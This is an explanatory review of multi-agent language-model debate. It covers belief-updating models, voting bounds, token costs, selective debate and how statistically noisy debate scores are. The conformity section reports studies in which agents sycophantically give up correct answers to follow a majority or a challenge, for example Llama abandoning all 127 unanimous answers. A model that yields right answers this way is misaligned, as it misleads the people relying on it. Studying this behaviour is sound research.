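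Counting answers mostly averages the group's beliefs. For example, one agent might start with counts of 4 right and 1 wrong, which make it right 80% of the time, and another with counts of 2 and 3, which make it right 40% of the time. After one exchange, their expected beliefs in the right answer are about 0.74 and 0.46, and the average is still 0.6. If the better agent started with counts of 8 and 2 instead, each answer it read would move it less, and the average would rise to 0.61. A mixed group can therefore gain a little from counting if its better members are also harder to sway.

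### When a vote helps

Choi and colleagues also prove that voting works in large enough groups. Suppose N identical agents answer independently, there are K possible answers, and the right one is the most likely. Let Δ be the gap between its probability and that of the most likely wrong answer. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The bound approaches certainty as N grows. The right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer, even if its probability is below one half. An agent that is right 30% of the time can do well in a large vote if its mistakes are spread across many different answers.

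This theorem offers no guarantee for small teams in real debates. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it requires more than 50 agents. At 200 agents, it guarantees only that the vote will be right 63% of the time, although the true figure is above 99%. Choi and colleagues add a second bound, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), which applies to groups of any size if p is above one half. For five agents at 60%, it guarantees a success rate of 9.5%. The exact calculation is easy for two answers and much more informative. A vote among five agents is right 68.3% of the time if each agent is right 60% of the time, and 31.7% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

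Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer the model already favours on each question. A model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions in a benchmark and 30% of the time on the rest averages 60%. With two possible answers per question, a vote of five would score only 57.7%, because voting lowers accuracy on the hard half more than it raises it on the easy half. A similar effect may explain why voting did not improve the MMLU score of the weakest model Wynn and colleagues tested.

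### How well the counting model fits

To test the martingale prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five debating agents over five rounds. On most benchmarks it stayed nearly flat. For example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. Formal logic was an exception, where accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. In a more direct check on formal logic, they ran the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy just before that round. In six comparisons, three for each of two models, the two accuracies differed by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

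The flat stretch may leave out the most important step, however, because the published figures begin at round 1, which seems to come after the first exchange. Qwen scored 81.4% on arithmetic when it answered alone but averaged 54.0% in round 1, and on GSM8K it fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. If the agents had already read one another's answers by then, the first exchange lowered accuracy substantially, which the model does not predict. Some of the drop may have come from the length limit rather than faulty reasoning. Choi and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, and a debater that discussed its peers' solutions at length may have run out of space before giving its answer.

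A flat average is also weak evidence about what the agents are doing. They might be counting votes, as in the model, or ignoring one another, or weighing arguments well as often as badly.

The model's most serious omission is the arguments that agents give for their answers. Suppose four agents say that 3 + 4 × 5 + 2 − 6 × 2 is 25, and a fifth answers 13 and points out that multiplication comes before addition. In the model, the fifth reply adds one to the count for 13, just as a bare "13" would. A competent agent would check the point and change its answer, however many others had said 25. Debate is supposed to work through replies like this one. Because the model covers only debates in which arguments have no effect, it cannot show that debate must fail.

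Choi and colleagues estimated how much a bias towards the truth could add by letting agents keep any correct answer permanently. After five exchanges, Qwen's score on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, and its average over seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting alone. The method requires the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. It also gives a generous estimate of what discussion could achieve, because agents can improve under it without any discussion. An agent that is right on 60% of independent attempts would reach 84% on its second attempt by keeping right answers and retrying wrong ones, without reading its peers' answers.

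Their practical versions, in which agents favour the previous majority's answer, did not beat the vote, and the worked example shows why. If all five agents copied the majority, each agent's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, but the next vote would return the same answer as the last.

### Adding the ability to judge an argument

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the model with what they call private critique. After reading the debate, an agent forms its own assessment and adds that to its counts as well:

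new counts = old counts + critique + w × answers seen.

The weight w determines how strongly the agent responds to the number of peers behind each answer. Suppose the critique adds m counts in total, of which b are expected to go to the right answer. If the agent's critique were no better than its existing belief, b would equal mp. Liu and colleagues call the difference, δ = b − mp, the critique advantage. Under the same condition as before, they prove that

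E[p′] = p + δ / (S + m + wn).

When δ is zero, this reduces to the result of Choi and colleagues. When δ is positive, the agent's belief in the right answer tends to rise. If bad arguments are more convincing than good ones, δ is negative and the belief tends to fall. The theorem does not determine which case applies to a given model and task.

Suppose the earlier agent, with counts of 3 and 2, sees five answers with w = 1, and its critique adds two counts, of which 1.8 go to the right answer. The critique advantage is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and the expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Counting the answers makes this increase smaller. If the agent ignored how many peers supported each answer (w = 0), the same critique would raise its belief to 0.69.

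Further exchanges add less because the agent has more counts, so each new assessment moves it less. Even if the advantage stayed at 0.6, the second and third exchanges would add only about 0.03 and 0.02. Liu and colleagues prove that a constant advantage guarantees a gain that grows with the logarithm of the number of exchanges. The advantage also cannot exceed m(1 − p), which shrinks as the agent becomes more confident in the right answer.

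A vote adds less after agents exchange answers, because they have read the same material and start to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe this with an effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the largest correlation between two agents' choices of the same answer. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent voters. Critique improves the individual answers, but the exchange also makes them more alike, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall, as Liu and colleagues observed on three of their four mathematics benchmarks.

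The worked example also shows that a critique has to be very good to improve much on a vote over the same number of answers. With five agents, a vote after one exchange would be right 74.9% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the first vote. But the exchange raises the number of answers from five to ten, and a vote over ten independent answers, with ties broken at random, would be right 73.3% of the time. A critique that puts 90% of its weight on the right answer, from agents that are right only 60% of the time alone, therefore gains less than two points over the ten-answer vote.

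Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that models can learn this skill. They had five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model vote and then exchange answers once. When the model had been trained only to solve problems alone, the exchange lowered its score by 0.6 points on average. When it had also practiced answering after reading two of its own solutions, the exchange raised its score by 4.9 points.

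### Right answers abandoned and wrong ones repaired

Average accuracy can hide a lot of movement. If a share p of the agents' answers are right before an exchange, and the agents abandon a share a of the right answers and repair a share r of the wrong ones, accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r.

An accurate model has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If agents are 80% accurate and abandon 5% of their right answers, they must correct 20% of their wrong ones to stay at 80%. For the same reason, simply counting the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can make an accurate model look worse at judging arguments than it is.

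Wynn and colleagues counted how answers changed in debates between GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested ten teams of three, some with identical models and some mixed, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Most answers that started wrong stayed wrong, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents that kept a right answer in the first exchange were less able to keep it in the second.

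Accordingly, debate lowered the vote's score in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but some are not. With one Llama and two Mistral agents, accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On the same benchmark, a team with one copy of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%, though GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

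A task whose reasoning is easy to check gave much better results. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. A small example from their prompts has exactly one spy. Violet says that the number of spies is odd, Uma says that Violet is lying, and Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave. Violet is telling the truth, so she is not a knave, and Uma is lying. Xavier cannot be a knight or a knave without contradiction, so he is the spy, which makes Violet a knight and Uma a knave. If an agent gets a role wrong, another agent can point out the contradiction.

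The experiments used puzzles with more players. There were usually three agents, and each first assigned a role to every player. The agents then discussed one player at a time, and each agent revised its full solution after every discussion. A vote on each player's role decided the result, and another model, such as GPT-5, broke ties. Wu and colleagues report the following shares of completely solved puzzles.

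| Players | One agent, before | One agent, after | Combined answer, before | Combined answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 36.0% |

The average agent became roughly twice as accurate, whereas under a martingale its expected accuracy would have stayed the same. This does not show that debate was the best use of the computation. Before the debate, the combined answer was worse than that of an average agent, as can happen when two weak models outvote a strong one, so it was easy to improve on. In a four-player debate, each agent also gave ten responses, including four revised solutions. Wu and colleagues did not compare this with a vote over the same number of independent attempts or with agents that revised alone, so the models may have solved many of these puzzles simply by trying again.

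For every model, agents in a correct majority kept the right role more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority ended up with the right role in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. Reversals of a wrong majority were uncommon, but they had the strongest positive association with solving more of the puzzle. When the agents began without a clear majority, the final share of correct roles was 8.5 percentage points higher, after adjusting for initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. A second pass through the players made no clear difference.

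Wu and colleagues attribute the successful corrections to sound reasoning. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the agents' reasons, and agents that followed highly rated reasons reached the right role more than 90% of the time. But the rating model was given the solution, and its instructions tied the highest rating for an agreement to correct behaviour, which makes this result less persuasive. The difference between strong and weak models when the majority is wrong is better evidence that some agents do more than count votes, although the strong models may already have been closer to the right answer.

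Qian tested newer models on questions without right answers, so the results show how readily agents change their answers but not whether they should. Pairs and trios of agents debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some groups were copies of one GPT-5.6 model, some were different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined a GPT-5.6 model with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, Qian told the agents to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone.

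The tone instructions greatly changed what the agents wrote but had almost no effect on their answers. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet across the different types of group, they ended with their original answer in 92% to 97% of cases. In one exchange, two models rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. When one challenged the other's argument that university is a fundamental right, the other conceded the point but did not change its answer. Some of this stability is unsurprising, since agents without a tone instruction already agreed strongly with most of what they read.

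Qian therefore instructed one agent to oppose the other's central conclusion. The recipients changed their answers in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates. Opposition lowered Qwen's support for its own earlier statement from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but this seldom changed its answer. Agents usually switched only after conceding outright. When an agent reported strong agreement after a peer had pushed back, it changed its answer in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, though each of these percentages comes from only 16 to 20 turns.

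The counting model gives an agent's own answer no more weight than anyone else's, and one measurement suggests that this is too little. Before answering a question, Qwen assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. Once its answer was in the conversation, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%.

### Yielding to the majority

When agents do change, they often move towards the majority. Researchers call this conformity, or sycophancy when a model adopts a view to please whoever holds it. Yao and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. According to Wynn and colleagues, they found that disagreement declined as debates went on, and that the decline went together with lower accuracy. Qian reports that Yao and colleagues also measured how often agents gave up a correct position during a disagreement. Wynn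 and colleagues also cite Estornell and Liu (2024), who described a "tyranny of the majority" in which minority agents tended to conform whether or not the majority was right.

Wynn and colleagues found the same tendency in their own debates. The more agents agreed with a right answer, the less likely an agent was to abandon it. The size of the effect varied with the model and the task. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral gave up right answers much less often than Llama did, so weak models are not always the most compliant.

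Yielding to the majority can be sensible, though. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time, independently, on a question with two answers. When two of them agree against the third, the two are right in 80% of cases. An agent that always gave way when outnumbered would correct four wrong answers for every right one it abandoned, and its accuracy would rise from 80% to 89.6%. But a vote over the first answers is already 89.6% accurate, so the group would gain nothing. If the outnumbered agent had a good argument, its yielding would hurt the group, because no agent would be left to make that argument in the next exchange.

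Deferring is harmful when an agent could have found the mistake by checking. Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage this by telling agents to maximise a payoff they would receive for each correct answer. The idea came from research in which paying survey respondents for correct answers reduced partisan bias. The instruction did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these changes increased.

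Some apparent conformity may only be inconsistency, since agents also change their answers when they reconsider alone. Hao and colleagues (2026), whose work Qian describes, compared agents that reconsidered alone, agents that saw only their peers' positions, and agents that also read their peers' reasoning. Showing some agents only the positions helps to tell whether agents respond to the arguments or to the number of peers who hold a position.

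## What does a debate cost?

Compared with a vote over the same number of answers, a peer debate uses more tokens, mostly for reading, and takes longer.

### Counting the tokens

If N agents debate for R rounds, counting their independent answers as round one, the model runs N × R times. If the question is Q tokens long and each answer is L tokens long, the agents generate N × R × L answer tokens and process N × R × Q question tokens.

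They also reread the earlier answers. In round r, each agent's conversation contains N(r − 1) of these, including its own, so the agents together read N²(r − 1)L tokens of old answers. Over the whole debate this adds up to

N² × L × R(R − 1) / 2.

A vote over N × R independent answers generates the same amount of text and skips this reading entirely.

If three agents debate a 200-token question for three rounds and each answer is 400 tokens long, together they read 600 tokens in round one, 4,200 in round two and 7,800 in round three. Some debates show agents only the previous round's answers, which reduces the rereading to N² × L × (R − 1) tokens for N agents, L-token answers and R rounds, following the formula in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026).

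| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent answers | 9 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 5,400 |
| Debate, agents see the previous round | 9 | 9,000 | 3,600 | 12,600 |
| Debate, agents see all earlier rounds | 9 | 12,600 | 3,600 | 16,200 |

The full debate uses three times as many tokens as the nine-answer vote, enough for the model to answer the question independently 27 times.

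In general, the full debate uses 1 + N(R − 1)L / (2(Q + L)) times as many tokens as the vote. In the example, doubling the number of agents to six raises this ratio from 3 to 5, and doubling the number of rounds instead raises it to 6. A longer question lowers the ratio because both methods include the question in every call. With a 2,000-token question, the ratio in the example falls to 1.5.

### Measured tokens and time

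Ferreira and colleagues measured these costs for debates of the same size (three agents and three rounds) and for votes over nine answers. Each figure below is the debate's cost divided by the vote's.

| Task | Running time | Generated tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.34 | 1.18 | 2.34 |
| GSM8K | 1.32 | 0.84 | 3.36 |
| MMLU | 1.74 | 0.93 | 3.51 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.82 | 1.10 | 3.80 |
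| Biographies | 1.95 | 1.26 | 4.09 |
| Mean | 1.61 | 1.06 | 3.42 |

The measurements fit the formula well. For three agents and three rounds, the ratio approaches 4 as the question becomes short compared with the answers. Biographies, which have short questions and long answers, came out slightly above 4 because the debaters also wrote more than the independent agents. Almost all of the extra cost came from reading, since the debaters read about ten times as many tokens as the voters.

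Larger teams read even more. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten agents debate for three rounds and cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before passing it on. In one configuration, the agents still read 20,432 tokens per problem and generated only 3,384. Across all configurations, debating agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that revised their answers alone, and were no more accurate.

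The transcript can also outgrow the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. With three agents that each had up to 40,960 tokens for thinking, the prompts in round three reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens. When Ferreira and colleagues ran such models with smaller windows, some agents had no room left to answer, and the scoring program counted their empty replies as wrong. Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on GPQA Diamond with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token one. In one set of comparisons, fixing this problem reduced debate's average deficit against voting from 1.84 points to 0.06. A researcher who uses a small window to save memory may therefore blame debate for errors that the window caused.

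Running time depends on how many answers can be generated at once. Suppose each answer takes ten seconds and the hardware can generate nine at once. Nine independent answers then take ten seconds, while nine answers spread over three rounds of debate take thirty, because each round needs the answers from the one before. In practice, each round lasts as long as its slowest answer. In some debates the agents speak one at a time, so nine answers take ninety seconds. Sun and colleagues avoided this design because its running time grows with the number of agents.

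Ferreira and colleagues found that debates took only 1.6 times as long as votes, about 20 minutes per 100 questions compared with 12. They processed the questions together on a workstation with two graphics cards, so the independent answers probably had to share the hardware too. For a single answer from a large data centre, the difference could be closer to threefold.

### What the tokens cost

Many providers charge more for tokens the model generates than for tokens it reads, so debate costs less relative to the vote than the token totals suggest. If generated tokens cost five times as much, the debate in the worked example costs about 1.5 times as much as the vote, instead of three times.

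Prompt caching narrows the gap further. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. An agent's conversation grows only at the end, so its round-three prompt begins with everything the agent had read by round two. If repeated text costs a tenth of the usual price, the debate costs about 1.4 times as much as the vote. Showing agents the whole transcript then costs hardly more than showing them the previous round, because the older text is cached. These prices are illustrative, and caching may not apply to prompts this short.

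Some providers charge the same price for input and generated text. In the *Statistical Scouting* study, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Bedrock service at $0.00022 per thousand tokens for both. Every call had to include the question's reading material, which was about 2,000 tokens long. They estimated that one answer cost $0.00044, a vote over three answers $0.00133, and a seven-call debate $0.00319. The debate cost 2.4 times as much as the vote, almost entirely because it made more calls.

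### Searching a judged debate

A single judged debate can take only four model calls, one each for the solution, critique, rebuttal and verdict. The number of calls rises sharply when researchers want to know what would happen if each side chose its best arguments, because they then need many alternatives at every step.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, built such a tree for each question:

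1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 50 solutions.
2. It wrote 50 critiques of each solution, or 2,500 in all.
3. It wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, or 50,000 in all.
4. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the resulting debates.

This took about 52,500 debater calls per question, which cost roughly $500 at Anthropic's batch prices, or just under a cent per call. Judging added only about $3 per question, because the judge produced only one word, "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probabilities of those words as a score. Another layer, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, would add a million calls and nearly $10,000 per question at the same price per call.

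To save money, the researchers turned off Sonnet's reasoning. They found that critics that couldn't reason first often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge less likely to believe the valid objection. A partial search could concentrate its calls on the most promising branches, but researchers would have to rerun it for each amount of selection on either side. The full tree lets them recalculate the outcome for any amount without a new search.

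### Fewer readers and fewer rounds

The easiest way to reduce the tokens used in a peer debate is to limit what each agent reads. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average input to one agent was 6,398 tokens when all five agents read one another's answers. The selective method of Sun and colleagues reduced this to 3,263, about half as many but still two and a half times the 1,278 needed for a vote. Their largest reduction, 71%, was relative to a method that uses more tokens, in which agents also review one another's solutions.

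Limiting how many peers' answers each model reads may matter more than choosing those peers carefully. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate, with each copy reading two peers' answers per round. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| How agents chose peers | When the debate stopped | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
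|---|---|---|---|
| Same two neighbours | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| Learned from other questions | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,600 |
| Two at random | Round 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Two at random | Round 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| Two at random | When answers had settled | 77.2% | 18,600 |

Stopping at round three saved 78% of the tokens without lowering average accuracy. The accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods, but the difference in token use is clear. The rule that waited for answers to settle used more tokens because it required two consecutive steady transitions between rounds, so it could never stop before round three and often stopped later.

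The best debate length varied by model. GPT-4.1 scored 96.0% on GSM8K after 14 rounds but 91.3% after three, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna did better after three rounds on all three benchmarks Wang and colleagues used to test it. Their main comparison doesn't include a vote over independent answers, so it shows how to run a debate with fewer tokens but not whether the debate was a good use of the remaining 12,400.

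Two agents may be enough for a debate, since *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that having more than two uses many more tokens for similar accuracy. Its debates end when the two agents agree. If they keep swapping answers from round to round, the system stops the debate and passes the question to another stage.

Other methods shorten the text. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), removing some of the communication saved little money because generated tokens were the main expense, so the method also cuts off answers in the first two rounds. With one set of limits, it scored 63.0%, compared with 60.7% for a full debate, and cost slightly less. With the same limits, it also beat a sampling method by half a point at a lower cost. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) converts the debate history into images that a model can read with fewer tokens, and claims a saving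 of more than 90%. Both methods still involve a wait between rounds.

### Debating only some questions

Agents can also give opening answers to every question but debate only some of them. In the worked example, the three opening answers take 1,800 tokens, and the two exchanges take another 14,400. If the agents debate only a quarter of the questions, the average falls to 5,400 tokens per question, the same as for nine independent answers to every question. Selective debate still has to outperform a vote among those nine answers, but it no longer uses three times as many tokens.

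The system in *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) decides from its confidence in a single first answer, like the confidence-guided system described earlier.

Confidence worked well as a way to choose which cases to debate in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), where models decided how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. The researchers then limited debate to the 14% of cases in which the first decision was least certain. When the confidence margin was below 0.6, debate improved many more predictions than it worsened. Above 0.8, it changed 49 predictions, 62% of them for the worse. More than a third of those changes were still improvements, and a confidence filter would lose these.

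*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* looks at this problem more closely. Hu and colleagues, all at Amazon Web Services, tested whether the agreement among three cheap answers can predict which questions need a debate. They used 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages, and 150 from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B answered each question in three ways:

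- One greedy answer of up to 960 tokens.
- A majority vote over three sampled answers of up to 320 tokens each.
- A debate in which two agents gave opening answers, rebuttals and closing statements, and a moderator decided. The seven calls had a combined limit of 960 tokens.

All three methods had the same limit on generated tokens but used different amounts. On MuSiQue, Llama's vote typically generated 26 tokens and its debate 518. The table's last column shows the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever at least one of the three methods finds one.

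| Task and model | One answer | Vote | Debate | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

No method was always best, although Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K may be due to a badly chosen sampling temperature. On MuSiQue, the perfect selector beat the best single method by about 14 points with both models. Some of that gap is probably luck, because rerunning one method would also get a few different questions right. The study has no control for this.

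To see how much of the gap a real system could close, Hu and colleagues sorted the MuSiQue questions by how much the three sampled answers agreed. The next table shows the number of questions in each group for Llama. A debate "repairs" a question if the vote was wrong and the debate was right, and "spoils" it in the opposite case.

| Sampled answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate repairs | Debate spoils |
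|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate corrected the answers to 16 questions and spoiled the answers to only two. Of the 47 questions that debate corrected, 31 (66%) had at least two matching answers, so a rule that holds debates only when all three differ would miss them. (The abstract describes these 31 as unanimous, but the study's tables show that only 17 were.) A rule based only on the level of agreement cannot distinguish the 17 unanimous questions that debate corrected from the 18 that it spoiled, even with more data or a better classifier.

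Debate was safe when all three answers differed largely because the vote was right on only 12 of those questions, which left few right answers to spoil. The pattern is clearer with Ministral, whose answers all differed on 93 questions. The vote was right on about 18 of them, and debate spoiled nine, or about half. Debate still improved the overall result because it corrected 14 wrong answers. Disagreement therefore identifies questions where a debate can do little harm, even if the debaters are poor at protecting a right answer.

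Using debate only when all three answers differed raised accuracy to 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points above the best single method for each model. The confidence intervals for both gains include zero, and the gain is still not statistically significant when the two models' results are combined. A perfect choice between voting and debate would have gained much more; the rule achieved 11% of that gain with Llama and 19% with Ministral. More complicated rules, which also used the lengths of the question and the passages, did no better, though 300 questions are too few to train them well.

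For each of the 127 unanimous questions, Hu and colleagues also prompted Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then to choose whether to change or keep the answer. It chose to change all 127, including the 66 that were right. The model may have given up its answers too easily when challenged, or it may just have followed a prompt that demanded an objection. Either way, the test did not show which questions needed a debate.

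Selective debate was cheaper than debating every question, but the published saving looks too large. Hu and colleagues put the daily cost of 10,000 questions at $13.26 for voting, $31.94 for debate and $16.19 for the selective rule. The last figure is based on about 3.6 calls per question, whereas three calls for every question and seven more for a quarter of them average about 4.7, which would raise the daily cost to about $21. The same money would buy nearly five independent answers to every question instead of three. Hu and colleagues did not compare selective debate with that option.

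## How noisy is a score that comes from debates?

A benchmark score would change somewhat if researchers picked different questions or ran the same model again. A debate uses many answers but produces only one result per question, so debate scores are about as noisy as single-answer scores. With 100 questions, a common number in the experiments described above, this noise is often larger than the difference between the scores for debate and voting.

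### Noise from the questions and noise from the model

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. Each question has its own success rate, the share of attempts the model would get right if it answered that question many times. A score can be too high because the benchmark happens to contain easy questions, or because the model happened to succeed on questions it often gets wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first source data noise and the second prediction noise.

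Let B be the variance of the success rates across questions. Let W be the variance of a single result on one question, averaged over the questions. If the model answers each of n questions K times and the researcher averages the results, the standard error of the score is

SE = √((B + W/K) / n).

The true score lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on average and B is 0.12. When every answer is either right or wrong, B and W add up to the mean score times one minus the mean score. Here the sum is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so W is 0.09.

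| Answers per question | Standard error, 100 questions | Standard error, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 9 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, whereas adding questions also reduces the noise from the choice of questions. With 900 calls, nine answers to each of 100 questions give a standard error of 3.6 points, while one answer to each of 900 questions would give 1.5 points.

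A debate with three agents and three rounds also takes nine calls per question, but it ends in one verdict, which is right or wrong. If its accuracy on 100 questions is 76%, its standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or 4.3 points. A vote over nine answers also gives one verdict per question, so its standard error is the same at that accuracy. Only the average of the nine separate answers has the smaller error of 3.6 points, and it measures how well the model does with one answer. A researcher would need 81 calls per question to average nine debates.

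Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every rate above one half into 1 and every other rate into 0. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4, so a single run is exactly as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer reduces the noise.

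When a model answers without written reasoning, researchers can instead score the probability it gives to the right answer, which removes W without changing the model's behaviour. Arcadia Alignment scored its judge's "yes" and "no" this way. But in a judged debate, this removes only the noise in the judge's final choice, because the debaters would still make different speeches if they debated again.

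### Comparing two methods on the same questions

When two methods answer the same questions, both score higher on the easy ones and lower on the hard ones, so part of the noise cancels out in the difference between their scores. To measure the remaining noise, the researcher calculates the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that models with similar overall accuracy also do similarly on individual questions, and that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

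Suppose debate repairs 8% of all questions, turning a wrong answer into a right one, and breaks 5%. The gain is three points. If r is the share repaired and b the share broken, the standard error of the gain is

√((r + b − (r − b)²) / n),

which is 3.6 points on 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of four points to a gain of ten. Counting the changed questions leads to the same conclusion. With eight repairs and five breaks, debate has won eight of 13 contests, and a fair coin would come up heads at least eight times in 13 tosses 29% of the time.

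Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions an experiment needs. If v is the variance of the difference on one question and δ is the true gain, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

In the example, v is 0.129 and δ is 0.03, so the experiment needs about 1,125 questions. If the accuracies were 70% and 73% and the researcher ignored the pairing, each method would need about 3,550.

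In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. But the example uses probabilities as scores, so it has no prediction noise. If each model instead gave one sampled answer per question, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same formula would give nearly 3,900 questions.

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Llama's debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers on 300 MuSiQue questions but changed 37 right answers to wrong ones. The gain of 3.3 points has a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Using debate only when all three sampled answers differed produced a gain of 1.3 points, with a confidence interval from −3.7 to 5.3. Judging by the width of that interval, Hu and colleagues would have needed more than 7,000 questions to detect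 such a small gain reliably.

Repairs and breaks also occur when nothing has improved. In the earlier example with 70% accuracy and a W of 0.09, a second independent answer would repair 9% of the questions and break another 9% because the model is inconsistent. A debate that changes 13% of the results may therefore change fewer than a second attempt without debate would. The more useful measure is the difference between repairs and breaks, compared with the same difference after agents reconsider alone.

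The noise also depends on what the debate is compared with. If researchers compare it with a vote over its own opening answers, both methods share the same lucky and unlucky first attempts, so much of the prediction noise cancels too and the effect of the exchange is easier to detect. Comparing it with a vote over nine fresh answers, as many as the debate uses, takes more questions because those answers vary independently of the debate's.

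When researchers test many models separately, some differences will be significant by chance. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting for 23 models on GPQA Diamond and found four significant differences, two in favour of each method. At the 5% level, about one of the 23 differences would be significant even if the methods were equally good for every model.

### Verdicts that share a debate

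These formulas assume that the results are independent. If five judges read the same debate, their verdicts are not independent, because a persuasive argument for the wrong answer may mislead several of them. Counting each verdict as a separate result makes the score look more precise than it is.

The usual correction groups related results into clusters. If SE₀ is the ordinary standard error over n results, sᵢ is one result and s̄ is their mean, then the corrected standard error satisfies

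SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different results from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Suppose five judges assess each of 100 debates, their accuracy is 70%, and any two verdicts on the same debate have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the 500 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Accounting for the correlation raises it to 3.5 points, the same as for about 167 independent verdicts. Adding more judges per debate could not bring the standard error below 3.2 points.

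Corrections of this size occur in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

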